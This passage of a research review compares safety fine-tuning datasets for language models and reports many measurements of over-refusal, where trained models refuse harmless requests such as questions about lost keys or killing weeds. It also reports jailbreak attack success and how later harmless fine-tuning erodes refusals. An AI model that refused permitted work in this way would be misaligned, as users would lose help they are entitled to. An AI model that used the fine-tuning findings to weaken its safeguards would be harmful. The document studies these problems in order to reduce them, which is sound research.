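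| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 97.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 96.1 | 37.4 | 75.8 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 82.3 | 36.8 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 33.2 | 76.6 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 89.3 | 28.5 | 79.4 | 89.9 | 28.5 | 79.7 |

Training on LIS gave both models their best F1 because they refused far fewer harmless prompts, but it left them less safe than training on a random sample of either TRIDENT set. The safety gap was larger for disguised requests. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the Qwen model gave unsafe responses to 26.2% after training on LIS, 13.4% after training on the random TRIDENT-Edge sample and 8.8% after training on all of TRIDENT-Edge. A developer who worries mainly about jailbreaks might reasonably prefer the full set despite its lower F1.

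The TRIDENT results give the critics only modest support. Training on a full set made the model slightly safer than training on a random 2,400 examples in all four comparisons. Over-refusal rose in three of them, by at most five percentage points, even though the full sets were about 8 and 11 times as large. F1 rose by 2.6 points in one comparison and fell in the other three. Most of the over-refusal appeared with only 2,400 examples, so cutting the set to that size would not have fixed it.

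The WildJailbreak results favor keeping more data. Increasing the training set from a random sample of 2,400 examples to all 262,000 made Llama safer and reduced its over-refusal. On Qwen, safety hardly changed and over-refusal fell by nearly five points. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the TRIDENT sets do not, which probably explains why only WildJailbreak reduced over-refusal consistently as it grew. Training on the full set also took about 16,000 updates, compared with 150 for the sample, but extra training did not have the same effect with TRIDENT.

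The ranking also depends on which tests of over-refusal go into the average. LIS did especially well on FalseReject, where the Llama model refused 10.5% of the prompts after training on LIS, compared with 48.7% after training on all of WildJailbreak. The method for writing LIS's borderline prompts was modelled on the one behind FalseReject, so this test probably favours LIS. On XSTest, a handwritten test, the Llama model refused 34.8% of harmless prompts after training on LIS and only 6.4% after training on WildJailbreak.

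Without FalseReject, average over-refusal on Llama would be 32.0% for LIS and 23.5% for the full WildJailbreak set. WildJailbreak would then have the better F1 (82.4 versus 79.5), but LIS would still lead on Qwen.

### Separating selection from composition

LIS differs from a random sample of TRIDENT-Edge because a selector chose its harmful requests and because half of its examples are borderline prompts. The researchers also trained the Llama model on 2,400 examples of each kind alone, so the two effects can be compared.

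| Training set of 2,400 | Safety | Over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random harmful requests | 97.7 | 52.1 | 64.3 |
| Selected harmful requests | 97.9 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| Borderline prompts only | 72.6 | 18.1 | 77.0 |
| Half selected harmful, half borderline | 95.6 | 27.7 | 82.3 |

Selecting the harmful requests instead of sampling them at random made almost no difference to safety and slightly increased over-refusal, so F1 fell by four points. Replacing half of the selected requests with borderline prompts raised F1 by 22 points. Composition therefore explains nearly all of LIS's advantage over the random sample. A set with 1,200 random harmful requests and the same borderline prompts might have done as well, but the researchers do not report one.

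Selection did help in a separate experiment with 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core. Averaged over the six sets of harmful prompts, 13.1% of responses were unsafe with random examples, 12.2% with examples from different clusters and 8.9% with the paper's selector. However, examples chosen to cover as few safety features as possible gave 13.2%, about the same as random ones, which is odd if coverage is what matters. The experiment also used a learning rate ten times lower than the main comparison, where 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Core left only 3.1% of responses unsafe. Much of the selector's advantage may therefore disappear with stronger training.

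Selection may matter more for the borderline half. In another version, a language model decided which features were related to safety, and the researchers used its list to reselect both halves. Safety barely changed on either model, but over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1% on Llama and from 15.9% to 18.8% on Qwen.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) also varies both selection and composition. It compares models trained on the hardest half of a set of harmful prompts or a random half, with and without an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. For an 8-billion-parameter model, adding the harmless prompts reduced refusals of jailbreak-style harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%. It also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest prompts and from 3.1% to 7.9% with the random ones.

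Choosing hard prompts preserved more safety in that experiment. But across the two models tested, the added harmless prompts cut over-refusal by only 22 to 35 percentage points with the hardest prompts, compared with 35 to 49 with random ones. Some of the extra safety may therefore come from the models refusing more requests in general, harmful and harmless alike.

### More refusals or more borderline prompts

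To choose the size of LIS, its researchers first varied the number of harmful requests and then added borderline prompts. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Harmful requests | Borderline prompts | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 2.75 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 13.0 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.85 | 12.0 |
| 1,800 | 0 | 0.70 | 12.2 |
| 1,200 | 600 | 1.45 | 4.0 |
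| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.10 | 1.4 |

Tripling the number of harmful requests reduced unsafe responses by about three quarters and barely changed over-refusal. Adding 1,200 borderline prompts cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%, while unsafe responses rose from 0.85% to 1.10% (from 17 to 22 of 2,000 test prompts).

Both tests resembled the training data, so these figures are probably better than they would be on other tests. The harmful test prompts came from TRIDENT-Edge, and the same process produced the borderline prompts for training and testing. The levelling-off after 1,000 examples is therefore weak evidence of how much data a model needs to resist harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways.

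### Harmless requests that match the harmful ones

Adding ordinary harmless data may not be enough to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If a model trained to refuse burglary requests also refuses to help someone who has lost their keys, training it on a soup recipe does little to correct that. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally.

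They then took a Llama 3 model that had no safety training and trained it on harmful requests plus either 248 of these matched requests or about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Averaged over five tests of harmless prompts, the model trained with the matched requests refused 28.5% of prompts, compared with 89.6% for the one trained with the general instructions. The average attack success rate over three tests was 4.4% with the matched requests and 0.5% with the general instructions.

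The comparison with Alpaca may exaggerate the benefit. The model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems even after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, so the training was probably poorly tuned. Another test by Xue and colleagues is more convincing because it used the same method throughout. When they replaced the matched requests with looser paraphrases, the refusal rate on a set of ordinary conversations rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%.

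In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training on about 40,000 refusals raised the refusal rate for manipulation from 9.5% to 84.8%. Unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, even though the training covered only politics. But refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, so much of this apparent safety may have come from refusing almost anything that looked risky.

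In another experiment, the researchers added nearly 5,000 harmless counterparts of the political requests and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request. The model's refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on harmless requests and from 91.9% to 87.7% on harmful ones. It wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm, since a developer might accept it for political slogans but not for instructions on making a nerve agent.

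Over-refusal also depended on the source of the harmless answers. Replacing answers from an outside dataset with checked answers from the model itself cut the rate on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest increase in unsafe responses. A filter that scores only how well an answer is written would miss this difference.

### Borderline data and model size in Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on both adversarial prompts and borderline ones, which are similar but harmless, such as a question about stealing the spotlight from a best friend. It used a higher ratio of borderline prompts in the more difficult areas of risk. Its researchers concluded that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity, but they gave no figures for that comparison.

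The best mixture also depended on the size of the model. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. Larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so they achieved a better balance between safety and false refusals. A developer who copies a large model's proportions may therefore leave a small model less safe, while using a small model's proportions may make a large model more cautious than it needs to be.

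### Three kinds of harmful data and their proportions

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that the right amount of safety data depends on what the model has to learn from it. They divide safety data into three kinds. Explicit harmful data contains dangerous content without malicious intent, as in a neutral question about a banned drug. Implicit harmful data has malicious intent but no openly dangerous content, as in a sarcastic insult. Mixed-risk data has both malicious intent and dangerous content.

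Explicit data depends heavily on the model's knowledge. A model can respond safely to a question about acetomorphine only if it knows that acetomorphine is heroin. If it has only learned to be wary of words like this one, it may also refuse questions about acetaminophen, a common painkiller.

In experiments with about 260,000 general examples, Tan and colleagues found that implicit data improved safety little further after 3,000 examples. Explicit data kept improving safety on explicit prompts, up to 100,000 examples. They recommend a separate ratio for each kind of data.

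| Kind of safety data | Recommended ratio to general data | Amount for 260,000 general examples | Amount in their final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1:30 to 1:20 | 8,700 to 13,000 | 10,000 |
| Implicit | 1:100 to 1:50 | 2,600 to 5,200 | 3,000 |
| Mixed-risk | 1:200 to 1:100 | 1,300 to 2,600 | 1,000 |

After training on their final set of 14,000 examples, a Llama 3 model responded safely to 90.2% of 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app, compared with 70.9% after ordinary DPO with 20,000 safety examples and 77.6% with 60,000. But training on the smaller set also used a modified version of DPO that concentrates on the most important parts of each response, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data mixture alone. On two public tests, the Llama model trained on 60,000 examples was slightly safer than the one trained on 14,000.

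Tan and colleagues conclude that more data does not necessarily mean better safety, but in their main results, going from 20,000 to 60,000 examples improved safety on all three tests for both models. The same increase lowered Llama's average score over twelve tests of general ability from 67.3 to 59.8. None of those twelve tests directly measures over-refusal.

*DataRx* (2026) provides better evidence for their conclusion. It mixed safety data into fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Adding more examples from BeaverTails, which has many doubtful labels, made the models less safe. A small amount of data from Aegis, a cleaner set, sharply reduced attack success, although adding more sometimes raised it again. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests.

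### The choice of general data

General data protects a model's other abilities but can weaken its safety training. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined one safety set with each of three general sets. LIMA gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of general ability. OpenOrca, a collection of worked answers, preserved the most general ability but gave a smaller gain in safety. LIMA has only 1,000 examples, so its size may explain part of the difference.

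Mou and colleagues combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general examples from OpenOrca. Using more of the general examples preserved more of the model's ability but left it less safe. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues saw the same loss of safety with DPO, even between mixtures with the same number of safety pairs.

Leaving out general data entirely can severely damage a model. When Mou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a Llama 3.1 model on safety examples alone, its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. They also read outputs from models trained this way and found that the models often refused harmless instructions. Adding 12,000 general examples raised the MMLU score to 63.4%, but it also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from almost zero to 15.3%.

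One proposal is to change the training method instead of the mixture. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Trained with LoRA on only the 4,000 safety examples, the same Llama model scored 53.5% on MMLU and had an attack success rate of 0.5% on WildJailbreak. This could spare developers much of the search for the right proportion of general data.

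However, LoRA does not replace borderline data. Mou and colleagues tested knowledge, conversation, mathematics and programming in their main comparison, but a model can do well on all of these and still refuse to explain how to kill weeds. López-Ávila and colleagues also used LoRA, and their model trained only on refusals refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

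## Whether selected safety data protects a model that is fine-tuned again

Developers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training. A company might download a model and fine-tune it to summarise customers' messages, and this can weaken the model's refusals even if none of the messages is harmful. A filtered safety set may therefore work as well as a large one right after safety training, yet protect the model less after someone fine-tunes it on an ordinary task.

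Most comparisons of filtered and full safety sets test the model right after safety training, so they can't show whether its safety survives further fine-tuning. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, for example, tests at that point in its main comparison of LIS with much larger sets.

### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Every example in an ordinary task set shows the model doing what the user asked. To see how this affects a model, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how strongly it leaned towards refusing or complying at each layer as it began an answer. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger. Copying the final layer's state from the original safe model into the fine-tuned one restored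 96.9% of the lean towards refusal. The fine-tuned model apparently still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition.

This would explain why the damage is easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. However, the test prompts were openly harmful, so the repair may not extend to disguised requests.

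### 256 safety examples or 10,000

Guo and colleagues also gave two chat models extra safety training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Both amounts cut the attack success rate to zero, from 6.2% for Llama 3.1 and 7.3% for Qwen 2.5. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly, another general instruction set. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning, in percent.

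| Extra safety examples | Llama, Alpaca | Llama, Dolly | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| 256 | 85.7 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| About 10,000 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 67.8 |

The two safety sets looked equally good before the harmless fine-tuning, but the larger one protected the models better in all four cases, so a perfect score right after safety training is evidently a poor predictor of how long the protection will last. The models trained on 256 examples even ended up less safe than those with no extra safety training.

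The experiment is weak evidence about filtering, since nothing indicates that the 256 examples were a selected subset of the 10,000. Models trained on the larger set also received about 2,500 updates, compared with about 64 for the smaller set. The later fine-tuning was harsh enough to cut the MMLU score of the Llama model trained on 256 examples from 66.5% to 52.5%, so a more careful user might do less damage.

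When Guo and colleagues used LoRA for the later fine-tuning, attack success on the same Llama model rose to only 24.5% after 100 Alpaca examples, but reached 58.8% after 5,000. The larger safety set still protected Llama better, with attack success of 11.0% and 31.2%. On Qwen, attack success with the smaller set was slightly lower after 100 examples (0.1% against 2.5%) but higher after 5,000 (21.2% against 16.7%).

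### Safety examples that resemble the later task

A fairer test would compare a full safety set with selected parts of it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison, but mainly tests whether protection lasts longer when the safety data is unlike the later task.

They started with 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and had Llama 2's chat model write the responses. They scored each safety example $a$ by its average similarity to the examples in the later task, $T$:

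$$\text{sim}(a) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\cos\big(f(a), f(t)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the internal state at the end of the response, taken from a chat model without safety training. They ranked the safety examples by this score and took the top 1,000 or 5,000 as the high-similarity subset, the bottom 1,000 or 5,000 as the low-similarity subset, and a random subset of the same size for comparison. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on each subset mixed with 52,000 general conversations, then fine-tuned it again on the later task.

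The table shows the percentage of harmful responses for two sizes of Llama 2, before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat messages with summaries. The high- and low-similarity figures from before this fine-tuning are averages over subsets chosen for four tasks.

| Safety data | 7B, before | 7B, Alpaca | 7B, SAMSum | 13B, before | 13B, Alpaca | 13B, SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
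| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 9.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| 5,000, high similarity | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 | 16.7 | 52.8 | 80.3 |
| 5,000, random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 11.3 | 53.3 | 76.3 |
| 5,000, low similarity | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 | 10.3 | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| 1,000, high similarity | 21.7 | 48.3 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 | 85.7 |
| 1,000, random | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 | 28.7 | 59.3 | 80.0 |
| 1,000, low similarity | 21.3 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 24.7 | 50.3 | 77.0 |

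The low-similarity subset gave the most lasting protection. When the subsets had 5,000 examples and the larger model was then fine-tuned on SAMSum, it gave harmful responses to 70.0% of prompts with the low-similarity subset, compared with 80.3% with the high-similarity subset. Hsiung and colleagues report this difference as a reduction of "up to 10.33%", meaning percentage points. Some gaps were larger, including one of 20 points on a small Gemma model.

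Across four models, two ordinary tasks and two subset sizes, the low-similarity subset beat both the random and the high-similarity subsets in all 16 cases, though many of the individual gaps are small enough to be due to chance. On Alpaca, the random subset was the worst of the three in five of eight cases, so protection does not decline steadily as similarity rises.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model trained on safety examples close to the later task learns to refuse only within a narrow range, which the new training then disturbs. Relevance to the later task was therefore a drawback here. A filter that favoured safety examples resembling customers' messages, because the model will handle such messages, might make the model's protection less durable.

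### The full set after later fine-tuning

The same experiment comes closest to directly testing whether protection from a selected set lasts as well as protection from its full source. Before the later fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model was almost as safe with 5,000 low-similarity examples as with all 7,774 (10.3% harmful responses against 9.0%). After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the gap grew to nearly 17 percentage points. Across the four models and both ordinary tasks, the full set did better than the low-similarity subset in 14 of 16 comparisons.

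The 5,000 examples exclude the 2,774 most similar to the later task. Adding those back made the protection last longer in seven of eight cases. So similarity is a reason to prefer other examples when a developer can use only a fixed number, but not a reason to discard the similar ones. Extra training is unlikely to explain the result, because general conversations made up most of the mixture, so the full set added only about 5% more updates.

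This supports keeping volume, but the filter chose examples for their distance from a later task and did not screen for wrong labels, off-topic prompts or duplicates. All the responses also came from one model with strong safety training, so the discarded examples were probably sound. An experiment is still needed that filters a noisy pool, such as the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that Guan and colleagues used, and compares the cleaned part with the whole pool after later fine-tuning.

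### Adding safety examples to the later fine-tuning

A company that controls the later fine-tuning can also mix some safety examples into the task data. Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues equal to 3% of the task data. With these examples, the smaller Llama's rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning on SAMSum fell from 29.7% to 2.7% when its first safety set was the full one, and from 47.7% to 3.7% when it was the 1,000 low-similarity examples. A few hundred examples at the later stage thus removed most of the difference between the first-stage sets. The added examples helped less on Alpaca, where the same two models still gave harmful responses to 21.7% and 29.0% of prompts.

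Users want most of their training budget for the task, so they have a good reason to choose safety examples carefully. Pham and colleagues' method, behavior-aware sampling, takes equal numbers of refusals from each type of harm. They chose refusals of harmful requests because these reduced harm the most in trials with 50 examples of each combination of request (harmful or harmless) and response (refusal or compliance).

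With 150 selected safety examples, the average harm score was 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.48 for a random 150 and 2.37 with no safety data. The paper's headline claim is that 0.05% more data reduces harm by 41%. The 41% figure matches the best result with 100 examples, but 100 is 0.5% of the 20,000 general examples, and a random 100 reduced harm by 22%.

The main experiment also seems to have used the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training to lose. Pham and colleagues ran a smaller test on other models, including chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which do have safety training. The table gives the average harm scores.

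| Safety examples added | Llama 3, chat | Qwen 2.5, chat |
|---|---|---|
| 50, random | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| 50, selected | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 100, random | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100, selected | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Selection helped at both sizes, but doubling a random sample from 50 to 100 examples helped more than selecting the original 50. The same was true of the other two models tested. A developer with limited time might therefore do better to add 50 more examples than to build a selector.

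Pham and colleagues found that as they added more examples, over-refusal on XSTest rose noticeably and the gains in safety shrank. Their method removes harmless requests with helpful answers, which may add to the over-refusal.

### How DataRx finds what a model lacks

A good refusal example can teach a model nothing if the model already refuses that request. *DataRx* tries to find the examples that correct a weakness. It compares the response in each safety example with the one the model would give before the later fine-tuning, rather than examining what the task data lacks.

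The method first collects 100 safe refusals and 100 harmful answers and averages the model's internal states for each group. At each layer $l$, this gives a refusal centre $C_r^l$ and a compliance centre $C_c^l$. For a request paired with a response, $d$, the refusal score is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $h^l(d)$ is the model's internal state at the end of the response. The selection score is $R(d_{\text{safe}}) - R(d_{\text{own}})$, the refusal score with the dataset's response minus the score with the model's own.

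Three of the paper's examples show what the score selects. When asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, the model gave an answer that scored −0.10, while the dataset's refusal scored 0.14. The difference of 0.24 ranked the example near the top. Both responses refused a question about robbing the Louvre, and that example scored −0.02. For a question about slipping an insect into someone's food, the model refused but the dataset's response complied, and the example scored −0.27. The method can therefore rank redundant examples and bad responses below the examples a model needs. It should also rank a disguised request highly if the model complies and the dataset's response refuses, which makes it safer for rare cases than the refusal-cliff score.

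The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. They added safety examples from either BeaverTails or Aegis, one for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in total. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks and three safety tests.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3, BeaverTails | Llama 3, Aegis | Qwen 2.5, BeaverTails | Qwen 2.5, Aegis | Mistral, BeaverTails | Mistral, Aegis |
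|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Random | 59.2 | 7.5 | 50.1 | 13.8 | 88.3 | 37.8 |
| Longest responses | 50.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 86.4 | 83.1 |
| Random, rewritten to resemble the task | 20.5 | 6.1 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 72.6 | 30.1 |
| Behavior-aware sampling | 27.9 | 6.0 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 71.7 | 32.9 |
| DataRx | 13.7 | 4.3 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 62.4 | 30.0 |

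Adding fewer than 100 random examples from BeaverTails, a noisy safety dataset, nearly tripled Llama 3's attack success rate compared with adding no safety data. Examples that DataRx selected from the same source helped modestly. Part of this improvement came from considering only refusals of harmful requests, but behavior-aware sampling has the same restriction and did worse than DataRx in every column. Selection can also make a model much less safe. Choosing the longest responses from Aegis raised attack success on Llama 3 to 53.7%, even though random examples from Aegis worked well.

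The prompts in BeaverTails may be less of a problem than the responses. Pham and colleagues took about 3,000 of its harmful requests and had GPT-4o mini write new refusals for about 70 cents. At every sample size, the new refusals protected a model better than random pairs labelled safe in BeaverTails.

In the mathematics runs, more BeaverTails data made the models less safe, but the effect was weaker when the data was chosen with *DataRx*. More Aegis data sometimes raised attack success again. The researchers suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of harm, so the models learned those at the expense of the rest. If so, selecting data with a score based only on weaknesses also requires a rule for covering enough kinds of harm.

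*GR-SAP* (2026) makes safety examples a tenth of the later training data and, where possible, draws half of them from difficult cases and half from easy ones. Difficult cases are usually less than 10% of its pool, so a random sample of 1,000 would include fewer than 100 of them, while an equal split would include 500.

### Relevance to harm and relevance to the later task

These studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether safety data should be relevant, partly because they measure different kinds of relevance. Behavior-aware sampling selects for relevance to harm, DataRx selects for relevance to a model's weaknesses, and the similarity score measures relevance to the later task. An example can be relevant in any one of these ways without the others. A request to summarise two burglars' messages and fill in the missing steps is relevant to both harm and a summarising task, while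 a plain request for a burglary guide is relevant only to harm.

Which safety examples work best also depends on when they are used. First-stage safety training lasted best when its examples were least like the later task. But when researchers mixed safety examples into the later fine-tuning, making them more like the task helped. Rewriting random examples in the style of the task lowered attack success in all six columns of the table above. The rewriting may also have improved some poor BeaverTails responses, but it helped with Aegis too, where random examples already worked.

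A likely explanation is that training on chat summaries changes how the model responds to anything that looks like a chat to be summarised. This may undo what the model learned months earlier about refusing the burglars' request. If the request is among the new examples, the model has to learn to summarise ordinary chats and refuse harmful ones at the same time.

Both ways of using similarity require someone to know the later task. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect a customer's data, and Hsiung and colleagues propose that it keep several safety-trained models and start from the one whose safety data is least similar to the customer's data. A developer who releases a model for anyone to download can't inspect each user's data to choose a starting model, or add safety examples later. A safety set chosen to be unlike chat summaries may closely resemble the next user's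 task.
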